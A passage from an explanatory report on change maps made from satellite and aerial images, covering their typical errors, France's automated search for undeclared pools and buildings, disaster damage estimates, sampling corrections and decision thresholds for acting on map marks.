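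One of the software's filters could also cause it to miss real changes. The filter deletes any marked patch larger than 20,000 square metres to remove unreliable marks, so a new housing estate of 30,000 square metres, marked as a single patch, would disappear from the map.

### Common errors in cities

Many false alarms come from real changes that planners don't want to count. Around Washington, 57% of the false alarms came from changes to the outside of existing buildings, mainly repainted roofs and new rooftop solar panels. Around Baltimore the share was 30%, and mines, landfills and recycling sites accounted for another 33%. These shares are rough because they come from at most 100 checked marks in each area.

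Roofs appear to shift when the viewing angle changes, and tall buildings shift much more than houses. At 20 degrees from the vertical, the roof of a 60-metre tower appears to move about 22 metres, far enough to cross a street, and a model can mistake this shift for construction.

Misaligned images have a similar effect on low buildings. If two Sentinel-2 images are misaligned by one pixel, everything shifts by 10 metres. A warehouse 50 metres square then seems to have gained a strip on one side and lost one on the other. Together the strips cover 1,000 square metres, or 40% of the warehouse's area. The researchers who mapped Washington therefore aligned their images to within a fraction of a pixel.

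Construction also takes time, and a map may mark any stage of it, from cleared ground to a finished roof. In 2019, 78% of the changes detected around Washington and 86% of those around Baltimore were still under construction. If a city treats each year's marks as new buildings, it may count a three-year project three times. The date of a change can also be uncertain. At one site in Liège where builders had replaced an old building, two versions of the model detected the change in 2017 and the third only in 2018.

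Change maps are most likely to miss small additions. The missed construction around Washington and Baltimore mainly covered 200 to 800 square metres, or two to eight Sentinel-2 pixels. A 20-square-metre extension fills a fifth of one pixel. A sharper image may reveal it, but an extra storey can be hard to see at any resolution because the building's outline stays the same.

Dense informal settlements probably combine several of these problems. Where roofs touch, a new room can look like part of the house next door. Residents may replace a metal roof without building anything, or add a storey under a similar roof. A map could therefore show growth at the settlement's edge fairly well but miss most of the construction inside it.

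### France's search for undeclared pools

The French tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), uses a system called Foncier innovant to look for pools and buildings that owners have not declared for property tax. The system uses aerial photographs from the national mapping agency, which photographs the whole country every three years at 25 centimetres per pixel, according to a 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Some press reports, including The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions*, wrongly describe the photographs as satellite images.

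The software outlines pools in the photographs and compares them with owners' declarations. A tax official checks every mismatch before the tax authority asks the owner to declare the pool, according to a 2022 DGFiP press kit.

A trial that began in nine French departments in autumn 2021 found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in €10 million. According to The Connexion, a union official told Le Figaro that the software had mistaken blue farm tarpaulins, solar panels and industrial tanks for pools, and had measured a 28-square-metre pool as 56 square metres. The tax authority, the DGFiP, replied that error rates varied between departments and that test-phase results did not indicate the tool's final performance.

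The DGFiP has since told parliament that more than 60% of the automatic detections are false alarms. It deliberately chose a setting that allows this many because a stricter one would miss more untaxed pools, which it considers unfair to people who pay the tax. Its staff reject the false alarms anyway.

A list of suspected undeclared pools can be mostly wrong even if the software recognises pools well. Suppose a town has 1,000 pools, of which owners have declared 950. The software finds 90% of them, 855 declared and 45 undeclared, and mistakes 70 tarpaulins and other objects for pools, so its precision is 93%. Officials then use the tax register to remove the 855 declared pools. This leaves 45 undeclared pools and 70 false alarms, so 61% of the list is wrong.

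*Spotting Tax Cheats From Overhead*, an article on the trial, reports a much better result, with 94% of the taxpayers the system flagged having an unregistered pool. The 60% figure probably describes the raw detections, and the 94% the cases left after officials had removed the obvious mistakes. If so, most of the detections on the list were wrong until officials checked it. Even at 94%, about 1,200 of the trial's 20,356 suspected pools would be mistaken cases.

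This check takes a lot of work. The first national pass, in 2022, found 125,000 untaxed pools, according to *Relevé de conclusions de la réunion du pôle de coordination* (2025), minutes from France's national council for geographic information (CNIG). If at most 40% of the raw detections were right, officials had to check more than 300,000. In *L’intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, warns that AI can add to the finance ministry's workload by finding more irregularities to deal with and by making errors that staff have to correct. However, tax teams in the Puy-de-Dôme department, who were reluctant at first, reported that the tool saved them time.

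A photograph can't always show whether a pool is taxable. The tax applies to pools that are fixed to the ground and can't be moved without demolishing them, so officials often have to discuss the case with the owner. The software may also assign a pool to the wrong household if the pool is closer to the neighbour's house.

The system also needed changes before it could work in France's overseas territories, where many buildings have blue roofs that the software could mistake for pools. The DGFiP delayed the launch there until late 2024, partly to wait for new photographs and partly to train the software to ignore such roofs.

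The financial return appears positive. The Assemblée nationale's report projected that the first national campaign would bring in about €40 million for 2024, and 24matins' *Impôts 2026, l’IA du fisc élargit sa chasse aux abris de jardin* (2026) reports €40 million recovered from pools. Adding the trial's €10 million gives about €50 million, against a total project budget of €35 million. In April 2024, two senators judged that the sums billed were already nearly twice the initial investment. Part of the income was arrears, since a bill can reach four times the annual tax, but the pools stay on the register and bring in tax every year. A full account would include the hours that officials spend on false alarms.

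None of these totals shows how many pools the system missed. A new pass over two thirds of the country had found 40,000 untaxed pools by October 2025, but some of them were probably built after the earlier photographs were taken.

### From pools to sheds and houses

Since 2024, the DGFiP has also used the system to find buildings missing from the cadastral map, the official map of plots and buildings. *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (DGFiP, 2025) describes the process. Software outlines each building in the photograph and squares off its corners. It then measures how far the outlines are out of line with the cadastral map and moves them to fit.

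Without this last step, the system could report extensions that don't exist. If the cadastral map places a 10-by-10-metre house 3 metres to one side of its true position, a 30-square-metre strip of the house in the photograph falls outside the mapped outline.

An official then decides whether to add each missing building, and can move the outline by hand or ask surveyors to measure the building on site. Buildings added this way get their own symbol, so later users can tell that the outline came from a photograph. The photograph shows the roof, which may extend past the walls that a surveyor can measure. If the roof of a house 10 metres square extends half a metre past the walls on every side, the outline covers 121 square metres instead of 100.

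By October 2025, the French tax authority (DGFiP) had processed a third of France and was about to add some 275,000 buildings and pools to the map. In November 2026, 24matins and Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin* reported that it was extending its search to undeclared garden sheds and verandas. Structures of 10 to 15 square metres are the most exposed.

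Buildings are harder to identify than pools because they vary more in shape and colour. A critic quoted in The Connexion's *How French tax officials are using AI to track fraud* called the experiments on buildings "far from conclusive" and said automatic mapping was less accurate than sending surveyors. The tax authority wants to study more precise images for finding extensions, according to the CNIG minutes.

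These results may not hold for satellite images. A 10-square-metre shed covers 160 pixels in the French aerial photographs, 40 in a satellite image at 0.5 metres per pixel and a tenth of a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. But satellites can return much more often, whereas a shed built just after an aerial survey may go undetected for three years. In a 2023 reply to a written question from Christophe Barthès, a member of parliament, the finance minister mentioned satellite photographs as a possible later source of more frequent updates (*Foncier innovant*).

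### Finding unauthorised construction

A tax register does not show whether a building was authorised, because a building with a valid permit may be missing from it and an unauthorised one may be fully taxed. To look for unauthorised construction, a city has to compare a change map with its permits and then find out what the owner was allowed to build.

Dubai Municipality has tested change mapping using a model it developed with the mapping company Skymap Global. *Deep Learning-Based Assessment of Urban and Vegetation Changes* (Nuaimi, Salem and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which compares images from 2021 and 2022 taken by KhalifaSat, an Emirati satellite with a resolution of 0.75 metres. It marks new buildings, demolished buildings, extensions and changes to roofs. These categories are useful to a planning department because an inspector would treat a demolition differently from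 a new roof.

The model's overall accuracy was 82%, but this figure is weak evidence of how useful it would be to inspectors. The researchers trained and tested the model in Dubai on image patches they chose because they contained a relatively large share of the features to be detected. Those features would be rarer across the whole city, so precision would probably be lower. The 82% also measures how accurately the model classified images, not the share of its marks that inspectors confirmed as violations.

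Mumbai's plan from July 2026 is still exploratory, so it provides no evidence yet of how well the method works.

The French system, the closest available guide, suggests that comparing a map's marks with permits removes real construction that has a permit but leaves most of the false alarms, because shadows and towers that appear to lean in an image have no matching permits. Suppose a map marks 1,000 buildings as changed, of which 800 have really changed and 700 of those have permits. Inspectors are left with 100 buildings that changed without a permit and 200 false alarms. The map's precision is 80%, but only a third of the inspectors' visits will find construction without a permit.

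Some of those 100 may also be legal. The work may have been too minor to need a permit, or the permit may be filed under an old address. The comparison also misses violations by owners who have permits. If a permit allows two storeys and the builder adds a third, the roof outline still matches the approved plan.

A city that wants to know whether its change-mapping system works should publish how many marked sites its inspectors visited and how many violations they confirmed. It should also inspect a random sample of unmarked properties to look for violations the system missed.

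### Equal treatment, privacy and the burden of proof

The authorities mainly argue that photographs cover every garden, whereas inspectors can visit only some streets and may depend on complaints from neighbours. According to the Assemblée nationale's report, Foncier innovant helps to treat taxpayers equally and raises income for local government. France Urbaine, an association of large French cities, argues for comparing the system with what the same money would have achieved through physical checks. This is a fair standard, and even a list that is 60% wrong may work better than searching a whole town on foot.

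Software that covers all areas equally can still be less accurate in some of them. If it misclassifies blue roofs as pools, it will wrongly flag people more often in places with many blue roofs. Authorities could test for this by publishing error rates by region and housing type.

Critics also worry about the burden of proof. Once the tax authority writes to an owner, the owner has to answer, and a late declaration can bring a €150 fine on top of the arrears. According to the parliamentary report, many owners may have acted in good faith, and some pool builders falsely assure customers that a pool won't be taxed. An official's check may protect owners less than it seems to, because of what the Cour des comptes calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement.

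The finance minister replied that aerial mapping intrudes less on privacy than a visit, since surveyors need the owner's permission to enter a property. But the photographs let officials examine every garden in the country, whereas a visit affects one household, which knows about it. In an April 2024 report, the Sénat, the upper house, said that the law must expressly authorise and limit automated comparisons of data in tax enforcement. It also set out the principle that AI may propose decisions but never make them.

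This principle depends on having enough people to make the decisions. The number of French cadastral surveyors fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025. Much of the decline came before Foncier innovant, but Barthès argued that the government would use the system to cut more posts, and that surveyors already used the same photographs together with their knowledge of the area. The minister replied that staffing would be maintained. A later Assemblée nationale report on tax control in general criticises the DGFiP for overestimating what AI would bring in and using those targets to justify excessive staff cuts. Cuts could affect accuracy, because surveyors measure a building when a photograph leaves doubt.

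A demolition order needs much stronger evidence than a tax enquiry. The French trial suggests that about 6% of flagged owners have done nothing wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a letter the owner can answer, but not for a demolition order. A mark on a map can be a good reason to send an inspector. Before ordering a demolition, the city should also have the inspector's findings, the permit file and the owner's reply.

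## How map errors become errors in counts, areas and costs

Officials often want a total from a change map, such as the number of damaged homes or the area of new construction. The simplest way to get one is to count the marks, but

marked places = changed places + false alarms − misses

The count is therefore right only if the map has as many false alarms as misses. In the earlier example of one model in two places, 1,000 buildings in the city had changed, but the map marked 5,850. In the earthquake district, the same model marked 39,000 buildings when 40,000 were damaged, which is only 2.5% too low because 3,000 false alarms offset most of the 4,000 misses. With this model's 90% recall and 95% specificity, false alarms equal misses only where a third of the buildings have changed.

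The size of the bias depends on two familiar scores:

marked places ÷ changed places = recall ÷ precision

In the fully labelled square near Washington, recall was 31% and precision 76%, so the marked area was about 41% as large as the area that had changed. A developer can set the threshold so that recall equals precision, as Google did for each Turkish city, and the map's total will then match the total in the labels used to set the threshold. The totals may not match in another city, because precision varies with how common change is.

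### Correcting a total with a check sample

Analysts can correct a mapped total by checking a sample of buildings. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) recommends estimating the total from the sample's reference labels instead of taking it directly from the map. The mapped total has no sampling error, but the map's mistakes probably bias it. The estimate has sampling error but should be less biased, provided that the labels are more accurate than the map.

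Suppose a map marks 12,000 of a city's 100,000 buildings as changed. Inspectors check separate random samples of the marked and unmarked buildings, following the sampling rules described earlier.

| Group | Buildings | Checked | Really changed | Estimated total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 12,000 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 9,600 |
| Unmarked | 88,000 | 600 | 24 (4%) | 3,520 |

The stratified estimator adds the two groups together, giving each its proper weight:

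changed share = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the marked and unmarked groups' shares of all buildings, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of checked buildings in each group that really changed. The estimated share of all buildings that changed is 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.04 = 0.1312, or 13,120 buildings.

The standard error is

√[W₁²p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ (n₁ − 1) + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ (n₂ − 1)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of buildings checked. This gives √(0.0000077 + 0.0000496), about 0.0076, or 757 buildings. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 11,600 to 14,600.

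The unmarked buildings account for 87% of the variance (the square of the standard error), although inspectors checked twice as many of them as marked ones. Each marked building checked represents 40 marked buildings, while each unmarked one represents about 147 unmarked buildings, so finding one more miss would raise the estimated total by about 147.

*Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) warns that checking mostly marked places suits an estimate of precision but may not suit an estimate of the changed area. If the inspectors in the example had checked 600 marked and 300 unmarked buildings, the margin of error would have grown from about 1,480 buildings to 1,990.

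The map is still useful, even though its raw count is wrong. Without it, the inspectors would have to draw one random sample from the whole city and would need about 2,000 checks instead of 900 for the same margin of error.

Sampling the places where misses are likely as a separate group reduces the uncertainty further. *Leveraging the use of labeled benchmark datasets for urban area change mapping* does this with a 200-metre strip around the marked areas.

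### What the Jamaican ranges leave out

HASTE's reports also use a check sample, labelled from the image, to estimate the total number of damaged buildings with a 95% interval. After Hurricane Melissa, Robinson and colleagues estimated 31,000 damaged buildings in Black River (95% interval 26,000 to 37,000) and 18,000 in Montego Bay (15,000 to 20,000). Judging by the map's precision and recall, a simple count of the buildings marked as damaged in Black River would have been about 17% too high.

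The intervals show how much the totals might vary with a different sample, but they don't cover mistakes in reading the image. If the readers recognised only 80% of the damaged buildings and labelled 5% of the undamaged ones as damaged, the 62% damage rate they found in Black River would correspond to a true rate of 76%, or about 38,000 buildings, which is above the top of the interval. Checking more buildings in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong total. Adding up many towns wouldn't help either, because a tendency to overlook damage doesn't cancel out the way sampling errors partly do.

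The 31,000 damaged buildings are 62% of about 50,000, but only 45,000 footprints of any size were visible, so the total seems to include buildings hidden by cloud. Olofsson and colleagues note that a place where no reference label can be obtained has no chance of being in the sample, so whether the sample represents it is a matter of judgement.

The effect could be large. If the 50,000 are all the larger buildings in the area and cloud hid the same share of them as of other buildings, about 30,000 were hidden. If 40% of those were damaged instead of 62%, the total number of damaged larger buildings would be about 24,500, which is below the interval.

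The totals also cover only buildings larger than 50 square metres, so they leave out many small homes. The lab separately estimated 20,000 damaged buildings in St. Elizabeth parish and 21,000 in Westmoreland. Black River is the capital of St. Elizabeth, so the areas may overlap, and adding the four totals could count some buildings twice.

### Ten false changes for every true one

As calculated earlier, comparing two maps that are each 95% accurate, with independent errors, falsely marks 9.5% of unchanged places as changed. If 1,000 of 100,000 places (1%) have really changed, the comparison finds about 905 of them but also marks 9,405 unchanged places as changed. There are about ten false changes for every true one, and the mapped rate of change is 10.3% instead of 1%.

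Even maps that are 99% accurate would give two false changes for every true one. Each map would have to be about 99.5% accurate to give only one false change for every true one.

A city that only needs net growth can get a much better estimate by subtracting one map's total from the other's. If buildings actually cover 30% of the places in the first year and 31% in the second, the two maps show 32.0% and 32.9%. The difference of 0.9 percentage points is close to the true 1 point because the same error rates affect both totals. But if haze lowers the second map's specificity from 95% to 94%, the apparent growth rises to 1.6 points.

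Errors that repeat from year to year also make the comparison more accurate. If both maps mistake the same concrete yard for a roof, the yard doesn't appear as a change. In general, the share of unchanged places that the comparison marks as changed is

2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

where e is the error rate of each map and r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, the 9,405 false changes fall to about 1,900, though that is still nearly two for every real change.

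### Using three or more dates

Two maps made a year apart can't show whether a mapped change rate of 10.3% comes from real change or from errors. A third map made a year later can help, because real changes accumulate but random errors don't. If all the mapped change were real and permanent, about 20% of places would differ between the first and third maps. If only 1% of places change each year and the maps are 95% accurate, the figure would be only 11.1%.

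In this simple case, a planner can work out the true rate by hand. Doubling the one-year figure and subtracting the two-year figure gives 9.5%, the part due to errors. The other 0.81 points of the one-year figure come from real change, some of which the errors have hidden. Dividing those 0.81 points by 1 − 2 × 0.095, which also happens to be 0.81, gives the true rate of 1% a year.

*Improving Estimates of Transitions from Satellite Data* (Torchiana, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general version of this idea called a hidden Markov model. The model treats the true land use as hidden and the map labels as imperfect observations of it. It uses the sequences of labels to estimate how often land really changes use and how often the map mislabels each class. It can then find the most likely history of each place. For example, if the labels run field, building, field, the middle label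 is probably wrong, because few new buildings disappear within a year. The method needs labels from at least three dates but no ground truth.

Researchers tested the correction method on land use in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso from 2006 to 2010, where they had repeated records from the ground. The uncorrected maps gave rates of change 3 to 9 times the true ones, while the corrected rates were accurate. In Brazil's Atlantic Forest, false changes made the forest look younger than it was. Since young trees store less carbon, the estimated value of the stored carbon was $666 billion based on the uncorrected maps, compared with $774 billion after correction.

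The model assumes that, once the true land use is known, earlier labels don't help predict the next error. The concrete yard breaks this assumption, because a map that mislabels it one year will probably do so the next. Software that smooths each year's labels using earlier ones also breaks it, so Torchiana and colleagues used unsmoothed labels for the Atlantic Forest. The method suits annual maps of urban growth better than damage maps, which rarely have three comparable dates.

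### Did Toamasina recover in six weeks?

HASTE's two surveys of Toamasina, Madagascar, after Cyclone Gezani show how hard it can be to interpret a difference between maps. The February 2026 survey classed 55% of buildings larger than 50 square metres as damaged, or about 23,000. Six weeks later, the figure was 43%, or about 13,000. The drop of about 10,000 does not necessarily mean that 10,000 buildings were repaired.

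But the first survey covered 90 square kilometres and the second only 40. The figures imply about 42,000 buildings in the first and 30,000 in the second, so much of the fall in the count could come from the smaller area.

Errors alone could explain many of the switches from damaged to undamaged among the buildings on both maps. If the true damage rates are 55% for the February map and 43% for the March map, the published precision and recall imply that the February map marked about 32% of undamaged buildings as damaged, and the March map only 9%. If the same 55% of the shared buildings were damaged on both dates and the maps' errors were independent, the share marked as damaged would still fall from 68% to 50%, and about a third of the buildings marked in February would be unmarked in March.

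The 55% and 43% are probably corrected estimates, because Robinson and colleagues present Toamasina as an example of the same reports that they used in Jamaica, but they don't say so explicitly. If the percentages are instead raw shares of marked buildings, multiplying each by precision and dividing by recall gives 45% for both months, and the estimates would no longer show a recovery.

A better test would be to label one random sample of buildings in both images. If readers checked 500 buildings and found 60 that had gone from damaged to repaired, the estimated repair rate would be 12%, give or take about 3 percentage points. They could also record whether a new roof or only a tarpaulin had appeared.

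### From buildings to people and repair costs

After the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, Microsoft's lab estimated that 3,800 buildings in four cities were damaged. It overlaid its map on WorldPop, a dataset of where people live, and estimated that 160,000 people were affected. That is about 42 people per building, which is plausible for blocks of flats but far too many for small houses.

Each step from a building count to a cost adds uncertainty. Suppose the 13,120 changed buildings in the sampling example are damaged homes, and planners use these invented figures:

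| Quantity | Estimate | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 13,120 | 6% |
| Average floor area | 90 m² | 10% |
| Cost of rebuilding | $500 per m² | 20% |
| Average share of a building's value lost | 30% | 30% |

Multiplying the estimates gives a repair cost of about $177 million. If the errors are independent, the combined relative standard error is

√(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.38

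The 95% range is then roughly $85 million to $370 million. A perfect count would reduce the combined error only from 38% to 37%, so the planners would gain more from sending engineers to measure how badly a sample of buildings was damaged.

The estimated number of people affected is less uncertain because it takes fewer steps to calculate. If each building houses an average of 3.5 people, with a standard error of 15%, about 46,000 people live in the damaged buildings, with a range of roughly 33,000 to 63,000.

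These calculations start from a corrected count. In the earlier example of a city where 1% of buildings had changed, the raw count was nearly six times too high, and any cost estimate based on it would be too high by the same factor.

Map errors may also depend on building size. Suppose an earthquake damages ten blocks of 40 flats each and 100 single houses, and the map marks every block but only half of the houses. The map then includes 55% of the damaged buildings but 90% of the damaged homes, or 450 of 500. Dividing 450 by the building recall of 55% would give an estimate of 818 damaged homes instead of 500. A check sample should therefore record how many homes each building contains.

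Building type matters too, because a wave that destroys a wooden house may leave a concrete one standing. Using data from the 2011 Tōhoku tsunami, Geiß and colleagues deliberately added errors to the building types in a damage model. According to Earth Observation News' *New paper on Assessing the influence of exposure data quality* (2026), the first errors added to accurate data did the most harm, but the model still did better than a random baseline when many types were wrong.

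### Four cost estimates for Venezuela

In rapid assessments, analysts often have to estimate the cost of damage before anyone has inspected most of the buildings. RAPIDA, the UN Development Programme's assessment tool, combines satellite images, AI and other data to provide an initial assessment within 72 hours. Two days after the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, UNDP (2026) used it to estimate direct physical damage at $6.7 billion, with a range of $4.7 billion to $8.7 billion. The estimate covered housing and economic assets but not infrastructure.

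In July, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) put the damage at $37 billion, including $24 billion to buildings, according to UN Geneva's *Venezuela quake* (2026). Later that month, the World Bank (2026) estimated $19.6 billion using GRADE, its remote assessment method based on earthquake models and the value of buildings and infrastructure. Buildings accounted for over 73% of the World Bank's total, according to PreventionWeb's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE)*.

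In September, a more detailed post-disaster needs assessment put damage and losses together at $14.8 billion across seven states (Eljuri, 2026, *Estiman en 21.000 millones de dólares la reconstrucción de Venezuela*). The three earlier estimates left out losses, which are costs such as lost income.

| Estimate | Buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| RAPIDA, June | $6.7 billion, including other economic assets | no infrastructure estimate |
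| UNDRR, July | $24 billion | $37 billion |
| GRADE, July | more than $14.3 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Needs assessment, September | not given separately | $14.8 billion, including losses |

Neither of the July estimates for buildings fell within RAPIDA's range. A range usually shows the uncertainty within one method, and here the differences between methods were larger than that.

Damage alone must be less than the needs assessment's $14.8 billion, so GRADE's total was at least 32% higher than the later damage figure and UNDRR's was at least two and a half times as high. This is a worse match than usual for GRADE, whose results for 17 earlier events were 88–90% aligned with those of more detailed assessments, according to the World Bank. RAPIDA's accuracy is harder to judge because the September total also includes infrastructure and losses.

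The later assessment also estimated recovery needs at $21.9 billion (Morales, 2026, *Venezuela estima en USD 21.945 millones las necesidades de recuperación*). This is close to GRADE's $19.6 billion, but it measures what recovery will cost, not the value of what the earthquakes damaged.

The early figures depended heavily on models of the shaking and of property values, so the gaps between these estimates don't measure errors in damage maps. UNDRR's *Analytical estimate of damages caused by the June 24, 2026 earthquakes* puts building damage at about 3% of the value of the exposed buildings, which implies those buildings are worth about $800 billion. Lowering the 3% to 2% would cut the estimate by $8 billion, which is more than RAPIDA's total.

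UNDP based its debris estimate more directly on damage maps, which it combined with building outlines and heights (UNDP, 2026). The estimate rose from 1.2 million tonnes, including 332,000 tonnes of household goods, to 2.1 million tonnes. The increase does not clearly show that the first estimate was too low, because the later one also covers the Capital District (UNDP, 2026).

### How mapped change biases a regression

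Researchers also use change maps to study causes and effects, and map errors can distort the results even when the sample is huge. Suppose a city wants to know whether a new metro line led to more construction. In truth, 3% of plots near the line have new buildings, compared with 1% of plots farther away, so the difference is 2 percentage points. A map with 60% recall and 98% specificity in both places would show a difference of only 1.2 points. When the error rates are equal,

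mapped difference = true difference × (recall + specificity − 1)

Unequal error rates can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 1% of plots have new construction both near the line and farther away, but paved yards lower the map's specificity from 98% to 96% near the line. The map would then show about 2 percentage points more construction there. Including more plots would make this false difference look more certain.

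The bias is different when mapped change is the suspected cause. Suppose damage to a home lowers a household's yearly income by $2,000. In the sampling example, 80% of marked buildings and 4% of unmarked ones were actually damaged. If income is otherwise unrelated to the map's errors, comparing the two groups would show a loss of $1,520, or 76% of the true amount. In the earlier city with 15% precision, the same comparison would show a loss of only about $300.

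These biases can change conclusions about policy. Torchiana and colleagues cite a study of US farmland in which correcting for map errors made some estimated effects of biofuel policies 350% larger.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines a model's predictions for every place with correct labels for a random sample. For a simple average, it calculates

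estimate = average prediction everywhere + average of (label − prediction) in the sample

In the sampling example, the map marks 12% of all buildings as changed. A simple random sample of 900 would contain about 32 misses and 22 false alarms, so the correction adds 10 ÷ 900, or 1.1 percentage points. The estimate is about 13,100 changed buildings, with a margin of about 1,590. Using the 900 labels without the map would give a margin of about 2,200.

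The same idea works for a regression. Researchers first fit it to the predictions everywhere, then use the labelled sample to measure how far the map's errors shift the result, and subtract that shift. In the metro example, this would remove the false 2-point effect on average.

But a poor map can make the estimate less precise. If researchers checked 500 plots near the line and 500 farther away, the basic method would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 points using the labels alone, because the map's many false alarms add more noise than information. A later version of the method reduces this problem by giving weak predictions less weight.

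The method works even if the map is inaccurate or its errors are correlated, but it requires correct labels and a random sample, or at least one in which researchers know each place's chance of selection. The buildings an analyst picks to train HASTE can't serve as this sample, because the analyst chooses them by eye and the model has already learned from them. If the labels come from satellite images, the result will omit damage that the people labeling the images can't see.

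## What false alarms and misses cost when people act on the map

An error on a change map does harm only through the action it triggers or prevents. It may waste an hour of an inspector's time or lead to a family losing its house.

| Action | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a miss | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a rescue team | People trapped elsewhere, who wait longer | People trapped in the unmarked building | No, because nobody can give back the lost hours |
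| Scheduling an inspection | The agency, and the owner slightly | People living in or near an unsafe building | Usually, if an inspector comes before anything collapses |
| Paying aid | The funder, and households the money could have reached | The household that gets nothing | Partly, since late aid still helps but money paid by mistake is hard to recover |
| Ordering a demolition or fine | The owner and any tenants | Neighbours, and owners who followed the rules | A city can refund a fine, but it can't restore a demolished house |

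Whoever sets the threshold is often affected by only one of these errors. An inspection agency pays for every wasted visit, while residents suffer the consequences of misses, so the agency may mark too few buildings. France's tax authority, by contrast, tolerated many false alarms from its pool-finding system, and its own staff then had to reject them.

### The rule for acting

Let p be the probability that a place has really changed, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting avoids if the place has changed. Acting always costs C and saves L with probability p, so on average it is worthwhile when

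p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If an inspection costs 50 and averts a loss of 5,000 when the building is damaged, the threshold for inspecting is a damage probability of 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1%. A map with low precision can therefore still be useful. In the earlier city, where 1,000 of 100,000 buildings had changed, the model marked 5,850 buildings, of which only 15% had changed. Inspecting all the marked buildings would cost 292,500 and avert losses of 4.5 million. Inspecting the other 94,150 would cost 4.7 million and avert losses of only 500,000, because about 0.1% of them had changed.

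The city should mark more buildings. In the earlier example, a lower threshold found 50 more changed buildings and added 1,980 false alarms. About 2.5% of the extra marks are right, which is above the 1% needed to break even. The map's precision would fall to 12%, but the extra visits would cost 101,500 and avert 250,000 in losses.

The rule requires a probability of damage, and a damage score often isn't a probability. A city can estimate the probabilities by inspecting a random sample of buildings in each band of scores. If 6 of 300 buildings in a low band turn out to be damaged, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Visits to that band are probably worthwhile, but the range extends below the 1% threshold. The loss avoided is also uncertain. If an inspection averts the loss in only half of the damaged buildings, the threshold doubles to 2%.

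With a penalty, the main cost of acting arises only when the owner has done nothing wrong. Let H be the harm of penalising an innocent owner and B the benefit of penalising a guilty one. A penalty is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (H + B)

This is a more general form of the same rule. For the inspection, H is 50 and B is 4,950, which again gives a threshold of 1%. For a demolition, suppose a lawful house is worth 200,000 and removing an unauthorised one is worth 10,000 to the neighbours. The threshold is then 200,000 ÷ 210,000, or 95%.

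Even 95% is too low if the city can send an inspector first. A visit costs 50 and could save an innocent owner 200,000, so skipping it makes sense only if the chance of a mistake is below 0.025%. No change map comes close to that. An inspection is also fairer, because owners are entitled to evidence about their own house, and a map's average precision isn't evidence about any particular house.

### One map, several thresholds

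Aid payments fall between these two cases. Suppose a payment of 700 saves a household with a damaged home 2,100 in debt and lost income, but gives a poor household with an intact home a benefit worth only 350. A false alarm then costs a net 350 and a correct payment gains a net 1,400, so the threshold for paying is a 20% probability of damage.

| Action | Harm if the mark is wrong | Net benefit if it is right | Act above |
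|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |
| Cash payment to a poor household | 350 | 1,400 | 20% |
| Demolition without an inspection | 200,000 | 10,000 | 95% |

All the figures are invented, but the thresholds are so far apart that more careful figures would probably not change their order. A building with a 10% chance of damage should get an inspection and nothing else.

A map with only yes-or-no marks can't serve all these uses, because its maker has chosen one threshold for everyone. Google's thresholds in Türkiye suit a count of damaged buildings, but they would leave out many buildings that an inspector ought to see. Publishing the scores lets each user choose a threshold, provided that someone has checked how well the scores match conditions on the ground.

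### When there are too few teams

The rule assumes that an agency has the resources for every worthwhile action. After an earthquake there are never enough rescue teams. Each visit keeps a team from going somewhere else, so the order of the list matters most.

Suppose the city can pay for 1,000 inspections and visits the 1,000 highest-scoring buildings, of which 400 have changed. Picking 1,000 marked buildings at random would find only about 154 changes. The map's 90% recall matters little here, because 500 correctly marked buildings get no visit. If the next buildings on the list have a 20% chance of change, each further visit would cost 50 and save 1,000 on average, so the city would have a strong case for hiring another inspector.

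Badly calibrated scores do no harm here if they still rank the buildings correctly. The ranking can go wrong when a team merges lists from different places, because the same score can mean a much lower chance of damage where damage is rare.

Probability alone is also a poor guide when the losses differ. Suppose a block of flats with 40 residents has a 30% chance of having collapsed and a house with four residents has an 80% chance. The house is more likely to have collapsed, but the expected number of people in a collapsed building is 12 for the block and 3.2 for the house. If searching the block takes six hours and searching the house takes one, the house ranks first again, because the expected number of people per hour of searching is 3.2 for the house and 2 for the block.

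### Why misses stay hidden

An inspector who visits a false alarm finds out within minutes that the map was wrong. Nobody visits the buildings that the map left unmarked, so misses can go unnoticed for years. The agency can therefore estimate the map's precision fairly well from its inspection records, but it can't estimate recall from them.

The city can also misjudge where buildings are changing if it relies on these records. Suppose its 1,000 changed buildings are split equally between a district of detached houses, where the map has 98% recall, and a dense informal settlement, where it has 82%. Inspectors confirm 490 changes among the houses and 410 in the settlement, because the map misses 10 in the first district and 90 in the second. The records therefore show less construction in the settlement. If the city assigns next year's visits in proportion to this year's confirmed changes,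 the settlement will get 46% of them instead of half.

Retraining on these records can make the problem worse. If engineers label every unvisited building as unchanged, the 90 missed buildings will train the next model to miss that kind of construction.

Damage models can learn the same kind of error from image labels. *Now you see it, Now you don't* compares damage labels made from drone and satellite images. Among buildings labelled "major damage" from drone images, satellite labellers put about 24 in a milder class for every 10 they also labelled "major". A model trained on the satellite labels would tend to understate such damage too.

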